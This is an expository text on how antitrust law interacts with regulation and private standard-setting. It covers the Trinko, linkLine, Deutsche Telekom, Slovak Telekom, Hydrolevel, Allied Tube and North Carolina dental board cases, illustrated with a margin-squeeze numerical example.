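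Verizon had never dealt with its rivals voluntarily, so its reluctance to do so did not reveal its motives, and neither did its reluctance to lease at a price based on cost. The Court also distinguished *Otter Tail*, because the power company in that case already carried electricity for some customers and refused others, whereas Verizon had built its system for taking rivals' orders only because the Act required one.

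The Court then asked whether it should create a new exception, and regulation counted in Verizon's favour. The two regulators had found the fault, penalised it and measured the repair, so antitrust law would add little, and it could do harm. Orders went wrong constantly, often for innocent technical reasons, and a generalist court would struggle to pick out the deliberate failures. If it found some, it would have to supervise a detailed remedy for years. The Court predicted that this would distort investment, though it cited no company that had invested less for that reason.

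All nine justices agreed that the claim failed, but only six joined this reasoning. Justice Stevens, with Justices Souter and Thomas, would have dismissed the suit because AT&T, not its customer, was the direct victim.

### How Trinko differs from implied preclusion

Implied preclusion, which protected the banks in *Credit Suisse*, blocks antitrust claims that might otherwise have succeeded. In *Trinko*, antitrust law applied in full, and the claim failed because the conduct did not violate it. The Court treated regulation only as a reason not to extend the law.

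The difference matters for other claims. If Verizon had agreed with a neighbouring telephone company to stay out of each other's territory, the savings clause would have preserved a suit over that agreement, however closely the FCC supervised both companies. Implied preclusion can protect a bank from suit even over some conduct that antitrust law clearly forbids. But a savings clause does not help a plaintiff whose claim section 2 does not recognise, whether the plaintiff is the Justice Department or a private firm.

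### A margin squeeze in numbers

A dominant firm can use prices as well as delays to shut out rivals that depend on its network. In a margin squeeze (or price squeeze), the network owner leaves too small a gap between the wholesale price it charges rivals and the retail price it charges the public. Suppose the owner spends €8 a month to run a line, leases it to a rival for €14, and charges the public €15. The owner and the rival each spend €4 on billing, marketing and customer service.

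| Per line, per month | Network owner | Equally efficient rival |
|---|---|---|
| Line | €8 to run it | €14 to lease it |
| Billing, marketing and service | €4 | €4 |
| Retail price | €15 | €15 |
| Result | €3 profit | €3 loss |

The rival has to match the owner's price to keep its customers, so it loses money even though it is just as efficient. The owner could end the squeeze by raising its retail price to €18 or cutting its wholesale price to €11.

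Four internet providers in California that leased AT&T's lines to sell broadband sued the company in 2003, claiming that it had squeezed them in this way. (This AT&T was one of the former regional companies, which had bought its old parent and taken its name.) In *Pacific Bell Telephone Co. v. linkLine Communications, Inc.* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court analysed the two prices separately. AT&T had no antitrust duty to lease its lines to rivals, so it could set any wholesale price it liked. A low retail price is unlawful only if it is below cost and the firm is likely to recover its losses later by raising prices. In the example, the owner's costs are €12 and its price is €15, so an American court would find nothing wrong with either price or with the combination.

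The Court also worried about how judges would apply a rule against squeezes. They would have to decide what margin was "fair", which a rate-setting agency may take years to do, and then revise the answer whenever costs changed. Some supporters of the providers proposed a simpler test of whether the monopolist could profit at its own retail price if it had to pay its own wholesale price. The Court said this test had no basis in antitrust law, whether or not judges could apply it.

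By then the providers no longer defended the theory on which they had won in the lower courts, and all nine justices agreed that those courts had been wrong. Four of them, led by Justice Breyer, would have relied on AT&T's being regulated, but the other five laid down a rule that protects any firm without an antitrust duty to deal, regulated or not. The FCC had already withdrawn most of its broadband sharing rules in 2005, because telephone companies faced competition from cable, wireless and satellite services, but AT&T still had to lease its lines because of a merger condition.

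Lawyers still disagree about how far *linkLine* reaches. In 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit revived a claim that Duke Energy, a regulated utility, had used several acts to keep out a new power plant, and the court was willing to consider those acts together. After the parties settled, Law360's *Duke Energy Settlement Raises Key Antitrust Questions* (2026) cited *linkLine* in support of testing each act on its own.

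### Deutsche Telekom and the room left by regulation

The European courts have accepted the test that the U.S. Supreme Court rejected. Deutsche Telekom, formerly Germany's telephone monopoly, leased its local lines to rivals at prices set by the German regulator. From 1998 it charged them more for a line than it charged its own customers, so a rival would have lost money even with no billing or marketing costs. The European Commission fined the company €12.6 million in 2003, and the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the fine in *Deutsche Telekom AG v Commission* (2010).

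Deutsche Telekom argued that it could not be responsible for prices that the regulator had set. The Court replied that the company could have raised its retail prices, which were also regulated, but less tightly. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2008), the regulator capped the total price of a group of services and approved individual price changes under the cap. Deutsche Telekom had room under the cap to reduce the squeeze, but instead lowered its charges for ISDN lines, a digital telephone service. The Court accepted that the regulator might itself have broken EU law, in which case the Commission could have brought proceedings against Germany, but this did not reduce the company's freedom to change its retail prices.

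The Commission could rely on an unfair gap between the wholesale and retail prices, without proving that the first was too high or the second too low. To measure the gap, it used the "as-efficient-competitor" test, which asks whether Deutsche Telekom could have sold to the public without a loss if it had paid its own wholesale prices. In the example above, the owner fails this test by €3. The Court thought the test gave firms legal certainty, since a dominant firm knows its own costs and prices. This answers part of the American worry about vague standards. The authority also has to prove that the squeeze made it harder for competitors to enter the market. The Court found that the Commission had proved this, because rivals could not compete effectively without the lines.

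The two courts also disagreed about whether consumers benefit. With the wholesale price fixed at €14, the owner in the example can comply only by raising its retail price from €15 to €18, so every existing customer pays more. The U.S. Supreme Court feared this effect. The European judges thought consumers would do better in the long run, because surviving competitors would offer more choice and eventually push prices down.

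The company also complained of double regulation, an argument a lower EU court had rejected in 2008. According to the court's announcement, reposted as *Uitspraak Gerecht van Eerste Aanleg in de zaak Deutsche Telekom*, decisions by national authorities under telecommunications law do not limit the Commission's power to enforce competition law. The European Commission (2010) welcomed the final judgment as confirmation that national regulators' decisions do not shield dominant companies.

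In *Deutsche Telekom v. European Commission*, Robert O'Donoghue doubted that the company deserved all the blame. He argued that there would almost certainly have been no violation if Germany had adjusted the wholesale and retail tariffs as the law required and the regulator had considered its own duties. On his account, competition law was making up for failures by a government and its regulator, at the company's expense. The Commission had partly allowed for this by cutting the €14 million fine by 10 per cent because the prices were regulated.

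### Slovak Telekom and the regulatory duty to share

In *Slovak Telekom v Commission* (C-165/19 P, 2021), the Commission's case was easier to prove because Slovakia's regulator had required Slovak Telekom to give rivals access to its local lines. The Commission found that between August 2005 and December 2010 the company had undermined that access by withholding information about its network, imposing unfair terms and squeezing rivals' margins. In 2014 the Commission fined Slovak Telekom and its parent, Deutsche Telekom.

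Slovak Telekom argued that the Commission should have had to prove the conditions in *Bronner* (1998), the leading EU case on refusals to deal. In that case a small Austrian newspaper publisher wanted a larger one to carry its paper on a home-delivery service. The Court of Justice held that a refusal is an abuse only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the firm asking, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable, meaning that it has no actual or potential substitute. Few plaintiffs can prove all this. The conditions are strict to protect a firm's freedom to choose whom it deals with and its incentive to invest.

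The Court held that the *Bronner* conditions did not apply to Slovak Telekom because the regulator already required the company to share its lines, leaving it control only over the terms. The Commission still had to prove that those terms were abusive, but not that the lines were indispensable.

American and European judges thus drew opposite conclusions from a statutory duty to share. In *Trinko* the US Supreme Court treated the duty as a reason why antitrust law need not impose one, whereas in Slovakia it removed the main obstacle to a competition case. However, the Court of Justice held in *TeliaSonera* (2011) that a margin squeeze can be an abuse even when no regulator has ordered the dominant firm to supply its rivals.

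### The case for rebalancing

Howard Shelanski criticised *Credit Suisse* for barring suits consistent with securities law. In *The Case for Rebalancing Antitrust and Regulation* (2011), he argued more broadly that *Credit Suisse* and *Trinko* together had shifted too much of the work of policing competition onto regulators. An agency may prefer a few light rules, expecting antitrust law to deal with whatever they miss. If those rules make antitrust claims harder to bring, the agency has to choose between regulating far more conduct than it wants to and leaving some abuses without a remedy. Regulation also applies to a whole industry in advance, whereas an antitrust case can deal with one firm's conduct after the fact. Shelanski wanted to give public enforcers in particular more room to act.

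The law professor Andrew Gavil objected that *Trinko* departed from earlier principles on refusals to deal and reflected a preference for leaving firms alone that has since spread to other parts of antitrust law. He thought later courts could still distinguish the case and limit its effect.

Defenders reply that mistaken liability is the greater danger. Truth on the Market's *Justice Scalia, Monopolization, and Economic Efficiency* (2016) praised Scalia for weighing the cost of errors, especially the error of condemning lawful conduct. The facts of *Trinko* support them. Two regulators dealt with the ordering failure within months, while the antitrust suit took almost four years and ended with a ruling that the complaint stated no valid claim. Under the AT&T settlement, a single judge oversaw much of the telephone industry for twelve years, which illustrates the Court's worry about supervision.

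But AT&T is also Shelanski's best example, because an antitrust suit controlled it when its regulator could not. *Trinko* itself leaves room for antitrust in such cases, since the Court relied on a finding that the regulators had been effective and recognised that antitrust is worth its disadvantages where nothing in the regulatory scheme does the same job. A plaintiff facing an inactive regulator could use that passage to ask for a new exception. *linkLine* makes this harder, because the majority's rule did not depend on how well anyone regulated AT&T. Exempting public enforcers would not be enough either, because *Trinko* interpreted section 2 itself. The government would still have to prove the same violation as a private plaintiff unless courts or Congress changed what counts as one.

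### What compliance is worth

Verizon broke its regulator's rules and still defeated the antitrust claim. An American firm that obeys such rules is in an even stronger position if a rival complains about the terms of access. Compliance is not a complete defence, at least where Congress includes a savings clause that names the antitrust laws. The firm can still be liable for fixing prices, for selling below cost to destroy a competitor, or for ending a profitable voluntary arrangement, as in *Aspen Skiing*. *Otter Tail* also remains good law for a company that sells a service to some customers but withholds it from a rival.

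In the EU, complying with national regulation shields a dominant firm from the competition rules only when the regulation leaves it no commercial freedom at all, according to Mondaq's *Margin squeeze landmark judgment on the application of abuse rules*. A firm whose prices a regulator has approved must therefore check whether it still controls any decisions. Deutsche Telekom was liable for a margin squeeze because it could have applied to raise its retail prices and had not used that freedom to end the squeeze.

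The same reasoning would apply to a technical regulator. Suppose a safety agency requires every table saw to pass a test on a particular machine, and orders the dominant saw maker, which owns the only such machine, to test rivals' saws for an approved fee. The maker charges the approved fee but tests its own saws first, so rivals wait for months. In the United States, the rivals would have to complain to the agency, because an antitrust claim would probably fail unless the maker had previously tested their saws voluntarily. The European Commission could treat the delays as an abuse, and the approved fee would not excuse them, since the maker chose the order of testing. Under *Slovak Telekom*, the Commission would not have to prove that the machine was indispensable.

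Neither case would require a judge to decide whether the test was a good measure of safety. A European agency could protect the maker better by setting the order of the queue as well as the fee. It would then have to run the queue and change its rules whenever demand for testing changed.

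## Boiler and electrical codes: private safety standards in American courts

No federal agency supervises the private societies that write many American safety codes in the way the SEC supervises FINRA, so the societies can rarely claim implied preclusion. Courts judge their work under ordinary antitrust law. The two leading cases, from 1982 and 1988, concern a safety device for boilers and plastic tubing for electrical wires. In each, an established manufacturer used a respected code against a new competitor.

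### Safety as a defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers banned competitive bidding in its code of ethics, which forbade members to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the Justice Department sued, the society answered that engineers who competed on price would skimp on design and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), all eight participating justices of the U.S. Supreme Court found an antitrust violation.

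Justice Stevens reasoned that Congress, by passing the Sherman Act, had decided that competition produces better goods and services as well as lower prices, and that courts could not reopen the question. He thought that a general exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Act, and that an industry wanting one should ask Congress. The ban was also broad, covering simple as well as complicated projects and experienced as well as inexperienced clients.

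The Court also rejected the society's objection that the order against it violated its freedom of speech, as Middle Tennessee State University's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* explains. Quinn (1980), in *The United States Supreme Court Decision*, reassured fellow engineers that the ruling only stopped the society from forbidding bids and did not oblige anyone to bid.

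Stevens accepted that professional rules can regulate and promote competition, which leaves room for most safety standards. A boiler code, for example, lets buyers choose among approved boilers on price and helps a new manufacturer win their trust quickly. This defence is weaker when a standard protects people other than the buyer, such as neighbours who had no say in the purchase but may be killed if the boiler explodes. A professional society that defends a rule only on the ground that buyers would otherwise choose cheap boilers and put their neighbours at risk comes close to making the argument Stevens rejected. It would do better to ask a legislature to enact the rule.

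### The letter about fuel cutoffs

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a non-profit body that had over 90,000 members and published more than 400 codes and standards when its case reached the Supreme Court. Forty-six states had adopted its Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code. According to the Court's decision in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the code required every heating boiler to have a low-water fuel cutoff, because a boiler that keeps firing without enough water can explode. The cutoff had to stop the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of a glass gauge on the outside of the boiler.

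McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for decades with a floating bulb that tripped a switch as it sank. In the mid-1960s a small company called Hydrolevel began selling a fixed electrical probe instead. Boiling water surges and bubbles, so the probe sometimes registered a drop in the water level when the boiler still had enough water. Hydrolevel added a delay of 60 to 90 seconds to stop these false readings from cutting off the fuel.

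In early 1971 a large customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, switched from M&M to Hydrolevel. M&M's vice-president for research, John James, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. Its chairman, T. R. Hardin, worked for an insurer that specialised in boilers. The teaching case *ASME vs. Hydrolevel Corp* (1995) describes a dinner at a Chicago hotel where James and M&M's head of sales discussed the matter with Hardin. James and Hardin then worked together on a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to draw a negative answer.

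ASME's staff sent the letter to Hardin, as they did with most inquiries that had no standard reply. He treated it as "unofficial", which allowed him to answer without consulting the subcommittee. His reply warned that a time delay would leave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. A staff member signed the reply without checking it, and it went out on ASME stationery.

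The warning was misleading, as the Second Circuit pointed out in *Hydrolevel Corporation v. the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc* (1981). An installer can put the probe high enough on the boiler that the delay ends before the water reaches the critical level. M&M nonetheless copied the letter into a sales booklet called "The Opposition-Who They Are, How to Beat Them", and its salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device broke the code.

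Hydrolevel learned of the letter from a former customer in January 1972 and asked ASME to correct it. That June an ASME committee replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but the reply included a cautionary paragraph that James had suggested, and customers remained wary. A newspaper article prompted an internal investigation in 1974, which cleared everyone because the investigators did not discover that James had helped write the original inquiry. In March 1975 he admitted to a Senate subcommittee that he had helped write it and had destroyed his correspondence with Hardin. Hydrolevel sued that August. In 1979 it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for $86,000.

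### Why ASME had to pay

M&M settled for $725,000 and the insurance company for $75,000. ASME went to trial because its officials believed that the society had done nothing wrong and that settling would encourage other suits. The jury put Hydrolevel's loss at $3.3 million. The judge subtracted the $800,000 in settlements and trebled the rest, for a judgment of $7.5 million.

On appeal, the main question was whether a society is liable when volunteers misuse its name to help their own employers. The Second Circuit held that it is, relying on apparent authority, the rule that an organisation answers for an agent whom outsiders reasonably believe to be speaking for it. The Supreme Court affirmed, six to three. Chief Justice Burger, the sixth vote, thought ASME should lose only because the jury had found that it approved or adopted its agents' conduct.

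Justice Blackmun, writing for the other five, reasoned that Hardin's letter had hurt Hydrolevel because customers trusted ASME. Only the society could supervise its committees properly, and it had let Hardin interpret the code "without any meaningful safeguards". If ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have a reason to learn as little as possible about what its volunteers did. Blackmun also cited an internal M&M recommendation to keep James on, which credited him with getting code-making bodies to "legislate" in favour of the company's products.

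Justice Powell, dissenting, thought no society could protect itself under this rule. ASME received between 20,000 and 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone and might stop answering them. He added that ASME would now be liable if a building employee stole its stationery for M&M. That example seems exaggerated, since a thief holds no position that would lead outsiders to trust his view of boiler safety.

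Powell's worry about the cost was better founded. The Second Circuit had ordered a new trial on damages, and the second jury put the loss at only $1.1 million, or $3.3 million after trebling. But the parties were also claiming more than $4 million in legal fees, and the case settled for $4.75 million. ASME paid almost six times as much as M&M and the insurer together, although they, not ASME, had gained from the scheme. The settlement was about two-fifths of ASME's annual budget, as reported by the courts.

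Neither court had to decide which cutoff was better, because ASME's own committee had already said that the code allowed time delays. The Second Circuit called the question "obviously irrelevant". The Supreme Court noted that nobody was challenging a good-faith interpretation supported by health or safety reasons. It therefore left open what happens when a committee condemns a product in good faith but is wrong.

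### The packed meeting

The electrical case concerned the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes and revises every three years. Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia had adopted the code word for word, and many insurers and inspectors would not accept products that fell outside it. The code permitted steel conduit, the tubing that carries wires through a building. The dispute began in a more orderly way than the boiler case, when Carlon, a division of Indian Head, asked the association in 1978 to permit plastic conduit as well.

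Plastic conduit was cheaper to install, but it might give off toxic fumes in a fire. An expert panel, on which no single interest could hold more than a third of the seats, first rejected Carlon's proposal and then approved it after further tests. A simple majority of the members present at the next annual meeting could still overturn the panel's decision.

The U.S. Supreme Court described that 1980 meeting in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, had agreed with other steel companies and its sales agents to fill the meeting with new members. They recruited 230 people, 155 of them through Allied, including the wife of its national sales director. The steel companies paid more than $100,000 in fees and expenses. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote, and none of the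 recruits spoke about plastic conduit. The meeting sent the proposal back to the panel by 394 votes to 390. Without the recruits, the vote would have been about 164 to 390.

Carlon appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel companies had circumvented its rules without breaking them. Carlon then sued. The jury accepted that Allied had broken no rule and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe, but it also found that Allied had subverted the association's process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded $3.8 million, which the law would treble to $11.4 million. The award covered only the harm that exclusion from the code did to Carlon's reputation with buyers, not the sales it lost because governments had written the code into law.

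### Why petitioning immunity failed

The trial judge overturned the verdict because he thought the NFPA was so much like a legislature that *Noerr* protected Allied's efforts to influence it. The Second Circuit reinstated the award in *Indian Head, Inc. v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987), and the Supreme Court affirmed, seven to two.

Allied had a serious argument that influencing the association was the best way to influence the law, because state and local governments relied on the code and usually lacked the expertise to revise it. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, accepted that Allied had genuinely wanted to affect legislation, but gave several reasons why this did not make it immune from antitrust liability.

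- No government had given the association official authority, and its voters included people with a financial interest in the outcome.
- If a genuine wish to influence government were sufficient, competitors could fix a price among themselves and claim immunity because they hoped a regulator would adopt it.
- Allied had not merely tried to persuade an independent decision-maker. It had organised the votes that made the decision, and an agreement to exclude a product from a code is partly an agreement not to trade in it.

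Allied could still lobby legislatures, run a publicity campaign or present accurate scientific evidence to the association's experts. The Court limited its ruling to economically interested parties that exercise decision-making power in a private association of market participants.

The distinction between harm from the market and harm from government decisions also mattered in *Sessions Tank Liners v. Joor Manufacturing* (1994). A maker of new storage tanks had persuaded a fire chiefs' association to change its model code in a way that hurt a company that repaired old tanks. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled for the manufacturer because the repair company's losses came from public officials' decisions to restrict its work. A plaintiff may therefore find it harder to recover damages as more governments adopt a standard.

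Justice White, joined by Justice O'Connor, predicted in dissent that *Allied Tube* would discourage experts from taking part. He feared that a manufacturer that honestly argued against a dangerous product would risk treble damages if it succeeded, and that a jury would decide whether the product was safe. He also thought that keeping interested firms from voting would remove the people who understood the products best. Brennan replied that the ruling did not cover mere persuasion, but White's concern remains for a manufacturer that both speaks to a panel and votes on it. However, more than twenty states joined a brief supporting Indian Head, so many of the governments that used such codes evidently did not share White's fear that the decision would make the codes less useful.

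### Process and engineering

The Supreme Court decided only the immunity question and left in place the Second Circuit's finding of an antitrust violation. Allied had urged that court to protect a manufacturer with a genuine safety concern when the association's rules are fair and scientific evidence supports the result. It argued that judges understand fair procedure but often know little about the technical subject.

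The Second Circuit replied that Allied had violated the integrity of the procedure, even if it had followed the letter of the rules. It also rejected the scientific evidence as a separate defence, comparing this defence to the argument that a cartel's price is reasonable. The trial judge had told the jury that there was an objective basis for concern about toxic fumes. Allied therefore lost even though its safety claim might have been right.

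The Supreme Court's opinion gives technical merit a larger role. It recognises that private safety standards can benefit competition when they rest on "objective expert judgments" and the procedure prevents interested members from biasing them. Good evidence and a fair procedure are both relevant under this approach, but a judge can assess the second far more easily. Judges look mainly for these safeguards:

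- Openness: the people whom a standard affects can learn of a proposal, comment on it and see the reasons for the decision.
- Balance: no single commercial interest can control the vote, including any final vote by the membership.
- Independence: someone without a stake in the result reviews the work of those who have one.
- Appeals: an excluded firm can ask a different body to reconsider.

One safeguard does not make up for the lack of another. The NFPA had a balanced panel and two levels of appeal, but the steel companies prevailed by winning the final vote. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) treats participation by interested experts as ethical and valuable if the committee is balanced and its members disclose their interests and act in good faith. European authorities ask similar questions about private standard-setting.

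Courts are also more lenient toward a standards body that only gives an opinion. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a manufacturer complained that an oil-industry association had been slow to certify a new pump rod. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for the association because buyers were still free to use the rod. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), by contrast, a manufacturer alleged that gas companies had refused to supply fuel for a burner that their trade association had not approved. The Supreme Court allowed that suit to proceed. A standards body faces much less antitrust risk if it publishes a failing result than if its members agree to boycott the product.

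### The cooperation statutes

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 to encourage joint research, and extended it to joint production in 1993. The expanded statute, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research, testing and production. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement, they are liable only for actual damages for conduct that the notice covers. The statute does not protect partners who exchange price information the venture does not need, or who divide up customers. It also excludes most agreements that restrict how the partners market their own products, so AI developers could not rely on it for those agreements.

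The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 added standards bodies to this scheme. To qualify, an organisation must develop voluntary consensus standards through procedures that provide openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. Congress thus wrote into statute much of what courts had been looking for. The protection covers writing, revising and interpreting a standard and using it to assess products, but not price-fixing or market division.

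| Defendant | Test for joint activity | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying standards body that has filed a notice | Rule of reason | Actual |
| Qualifying standards body that has not filed a notice | Rule of reason | Treble |
| Company that took part in the standard and stands to benefit | Ordinary antitrust rules | Treble |
| Partners in a joint research venture that has filed a notice | Rule of reason | Actual |

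If the 2004 Act had existed in 1971 and ASME had qualified, the second jury's verdict would have cost ASME $1.1 million instead of $3.3 million. M&M would still have faced treble damages. But a successful plaintiff can still recover legal fees under the Act, and the fees in *Hydrolevel* exceeded the trebled verdict. A winning defendant recovers its fees only if the claim, or the way the plaintiff pursued it, was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith.

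The Act would have made no difference to Allied Tube. Leaving interested companies exposed may be sensible, since they have the strongest motive to abuse the process, but it does not resolve White's worry about experts. Even if a standards body is willing to adopt a strict standard, the firms whose engineers it needs may be afraid to vote for one.

### Table saws

The invented table-saw dispute in the opening section resembles a real one. Stephen Gass developed a blade brake of that kind, which works within milliseconds. His companies, SD3 and SawStop, offered the technology to major saw makers but could not agree a lasting licence with them. In *SD3 v. Black & Decker*, filed in 2014, they alleged that the saw makers had agreed in 2001 to boycott the technology, partly because anyone who adopted it would make the others look negligent in injury suits. They also alleged that the makers had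 voted as a bloc at Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing and standards organisation, to keep it from requiring the technology.

In 2015 the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit allowed the boycott claim to proceed but rejected the claims about standards. SawStop was already selling its saws under the existing standard. It complained that the standard did not force its competitors to use similar technology, whereas a typical plaintiff complains that a standard has kept its own product off the market. The court therefore did not have to consider how many injuries the invention would prevent.

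The boycott claim later failed too. The trial court found that SawStop had sued after the four-year limit that generally applies to antitrust claims, and the Fourth Circuit affirmed in 2018. No court decided whether the saw makers had agreed to the boycott. If a court had found that they did, the 2004 Act would not have protected them, because they were not standards bodies.

### Tests of security software

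In *NSS Labs v. CrowdStrike*, filed in 2018, NSS Labs, which tested security software and published the results, sued CrowdStrike, two other software companies and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). AMTSO, whose members included both software companies and testing firms, had adopted a standard for how testers should deal with the companies whose products they examined. NSS Labs alleged that the software companies had agreed not to do business with testers that did not follow the standard.

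AMTSO argued that the 2004 Act entitled it to the rule of reason. This threatened NSS Labs' complaint, which relied on the claim that the boycott was illegal per se. In June 2019 the Justice Department filed a statement urging the judge not to decide the question so early in the case. It pointed out that the Act protects only organisations with the required safeguards, including a balance of interests, and that whether AMTSO had them depended on facts the court had not yet examined. NSS Labs claimed that software companies dominated AMTSO.

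CrowdStrike and NSS Labs settled in 2019, and NSS Labs dropped the rest of the suit at the end of that year. The courts never finally decided whether AMTSO qualified as a standards development organization, so the case is useful mainly for the Justice Department's position. A standards body cannot assume that claiming this status will get a suit dismissed early, and may have to go through costly fact-finding to prove that its procedures were balanced.

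### What standards bodies did afterwards

ASME kept writing codes and answering inquiries. Before the Supreme Court ruled, it had begun publishing its written replies to technical questions, and the accompanying review revealed a few technical errors, which it corrected. *ASME vs. Hydrolevel Corp* adds that after the ruling the society strengthened its conflict-of-interest rules and began periodically reviewing whether its committees should continue. Fear of liability seems to have slightly improved ASME's technical work.

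The NFPA also changed its voting rules because of the 1980 meeting. At the time, new members could vote after 30 days; they must now wait 180. The NFPA approved plastic conduit for buildings of less than three stories in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987. These changes are weaker evidence about the effect of liability, because Carlon had dropped the association from the suit before trial. The association may have acted mainly to repair its reputation, since the trade press had criticised the meeting. Both organisations still publish their codes, with a 2025 edition of the boiler code and a 2026 edition of the electrical code.

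This history suggests that liability changed procedures more than it reduced code-writing, but the evidence comes from two large societies with established codes, which are the most likely to survive a lawsuit. Standards bodies supported the 2004 Act partly because defending such suits was expensive, and a smaller body might give up a rule sooner. The different outcomes in *Allied Tube* and *SD3* also give a cautious committee a reason to prefer weak rules. A manufacturer that cannot meet a strict standard may sue over its exclusion from the market. If the committee rejects the standard, the inventor of the safer product can still sell it, which makes it much harder to show the kind of harm that antitrust law recognises.

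## North Carolina's dental board: a state regulator run by the people it regulates

North Carolina's dental board had official authority, unlike the fire-protection association in *Allied Tube*, whose lack of it was one reason the steel companies lost their claim to immunity. The state legislature had created the board, its members swore an oath of office, and state law called it "the agency of the State for the regulation of the practice of dentistry". In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), six U.S. Supreme Court justices nonetheless held that federal antitrust law applied to the board, because practising dentists controlled it and nobody else in state government reviewed what it did to their competitors.

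### Raisins and wine

State-action immunity began with *Parker v. Brown* (1943), in which a producer challenged a California programme to support the price of raisins. The programme controlled the quality, quantity, timing and price of sales from the 1940 crop. Growers had great influence over such programmes. At least ten of them had to petition for one, a committee chosen from their nominees drafted it, and it took effect only if 65 per cent of the growers, with at least 51 per cent of the acreage, voted for it. But a state commission appointed by the governor also had to approve it after public hearings.

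The U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the arrangement would have broken the Sherman Act if private growers had made it among themselves. It upheld the programme because the state had adopted and enforced it, and Chief Justice Stone found no sign that Congress had meant to stop states from controlling their own officers. But he added that a state cannot protect private firms simply by authorising them to violate the Act or by declaring their conduct lawful.

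The test for telling a state's own policy from a private restraint that the state merely permits comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc.* (1980). California required wine producers and wholesalers to file their resale prices with the state, and one wholesaler's posted price bound all the others in the same trading area. In July 1978 the state charged Midcal, a wholesaler, with selling 27 cases of Gallo wine below the filed price. The state could fine a wholesaler for this or take away its licence, but it did not set the prices or review whether they were reasonable.

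The Court drew two requirements from its earlier decisions:

- Clear articulation: the state has clearly expressed a policy of restraining competition in this way.
- Active supervision: the state itself supervises how the policy works in practice.

California met the first requirement because its statutes openly allowed producers to fix resale prices. It failed the second, and the Court refused to let "a gauzy cloak of state involvement" protect what was essentially private price-fixing. The Court had recently upheld another California programme, which let established car dealers protest against a new rival nearby. Under that programme, the state held a hearing and decided for itself whether the new dealer could open.

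In *Hallie v. Eau Claire* (1985), the Court excused towns from the second requirement, state supervision, because voters can remove a town's leaders and a town that governs many things has little reason to favour one trade. The Court added in a footnote that state agencies would probably not need supervision either. That footnote was the most helpful remark in the earlier cases for North Carolina's dentists.

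### Forty-seven letters

Under the statute, the board had eight members. The state's dentists elected six, who had to be practising dentists. Hygienists elected a seventh from among themselves, and the governor appointed a consumer as the eighth. The statute gave public officials no way to remove an elected member.

Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s. By 2003 other people were offering the service for less, often from kiosks in shopping malls, and dentists started to complain to the board. Most objected to the low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. The board put a dentist in charge of an investigation, and its hygienist and consumer members took no part. The board's chief operations officer said the board was "going forth to do battle" with the newcomers. Eight of the ten people who served on the board during the period had earned substantial fees from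 whitening teeth.

From 2006 the board sent at least 47 cease-and-desist letters on its official letterhead to teeth-whitening businesses and their suppliers among manufacturers. Many of the letters stated or strongly implied that whitening was dentistry, and warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. In 2007 the board also persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn beauticians against offering the service, and wrote to mall operators suggesting that they consider expelling whitening kiosks. Non-dentists stopped offering teeth whitening in the state.

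Yet the statute did not mention whitening, which did not exist when the legislature passed it, and the board had no power to order unlicensed people to stop offering it. The board could have asked a court for an injunction, as any resident could, or written a formal rule, which a commission appointed by the legislature would have had to approve. Either way, someone who did not sell whitening would have considered whether it was dentistry.

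The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged the board in 2010 with an unfair method of competition. After a hearing, an administrative law judge found an unreasonable restraint of trade, and the Commission agreed. The Commission, whose expertise is in competition, also examined the clinical question. It rejected the board's public safety defence, citing "a wealth of evidence" that whitening by non-dentists was a safe cosmetic procedure. It ordered the board to stop sending the letters and to inform the recipients of its proper powers, but did not seek damages. The Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the order in full, and the Supreme Court then considered only whether the board was immune.

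### Why a state agency needs a supervisor

Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, distinguished between the state itself and the bodies that act for it. State statutes are automatically immune from federal antitrust law, and so are a state supreme court's decisions when it is making rules instead of deciding a case. Other bodies are immune only if their conduct is really the state's own. The parties assumed that the board met the clear articulation requirement, and the board did not claim that anyone had supervised it. The case therefore depended on whether a state agency needed supervision to be immune.

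The U.S. Supreme Court held that a state board needs active state supervision to claim antitrust immunity when "a controlling number" of its decision-makers are active participants in the market they regulate. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, thought that professional standards and self-interest can blend in ways that even the professional does not notice. He attributed this risk to the board's structure rather than to any dishonesty by the dentists, and he thought that calling the board a state "agency" did not remove it. In his view such a board resembles a private trade association more than a town council, and he quoted the warning in *Allied Tube* about product standards written by people with a financial interest in them.

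In *Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991), the Court had refused to remove a city's immunity over claims that officials had conspired with a local billboard company, because it did not want judges examining officials' motives. Kennedy reasoned that this made the board's structure more important, since courts that cannot question motives later must make sure a body deserves immunity before granting it.

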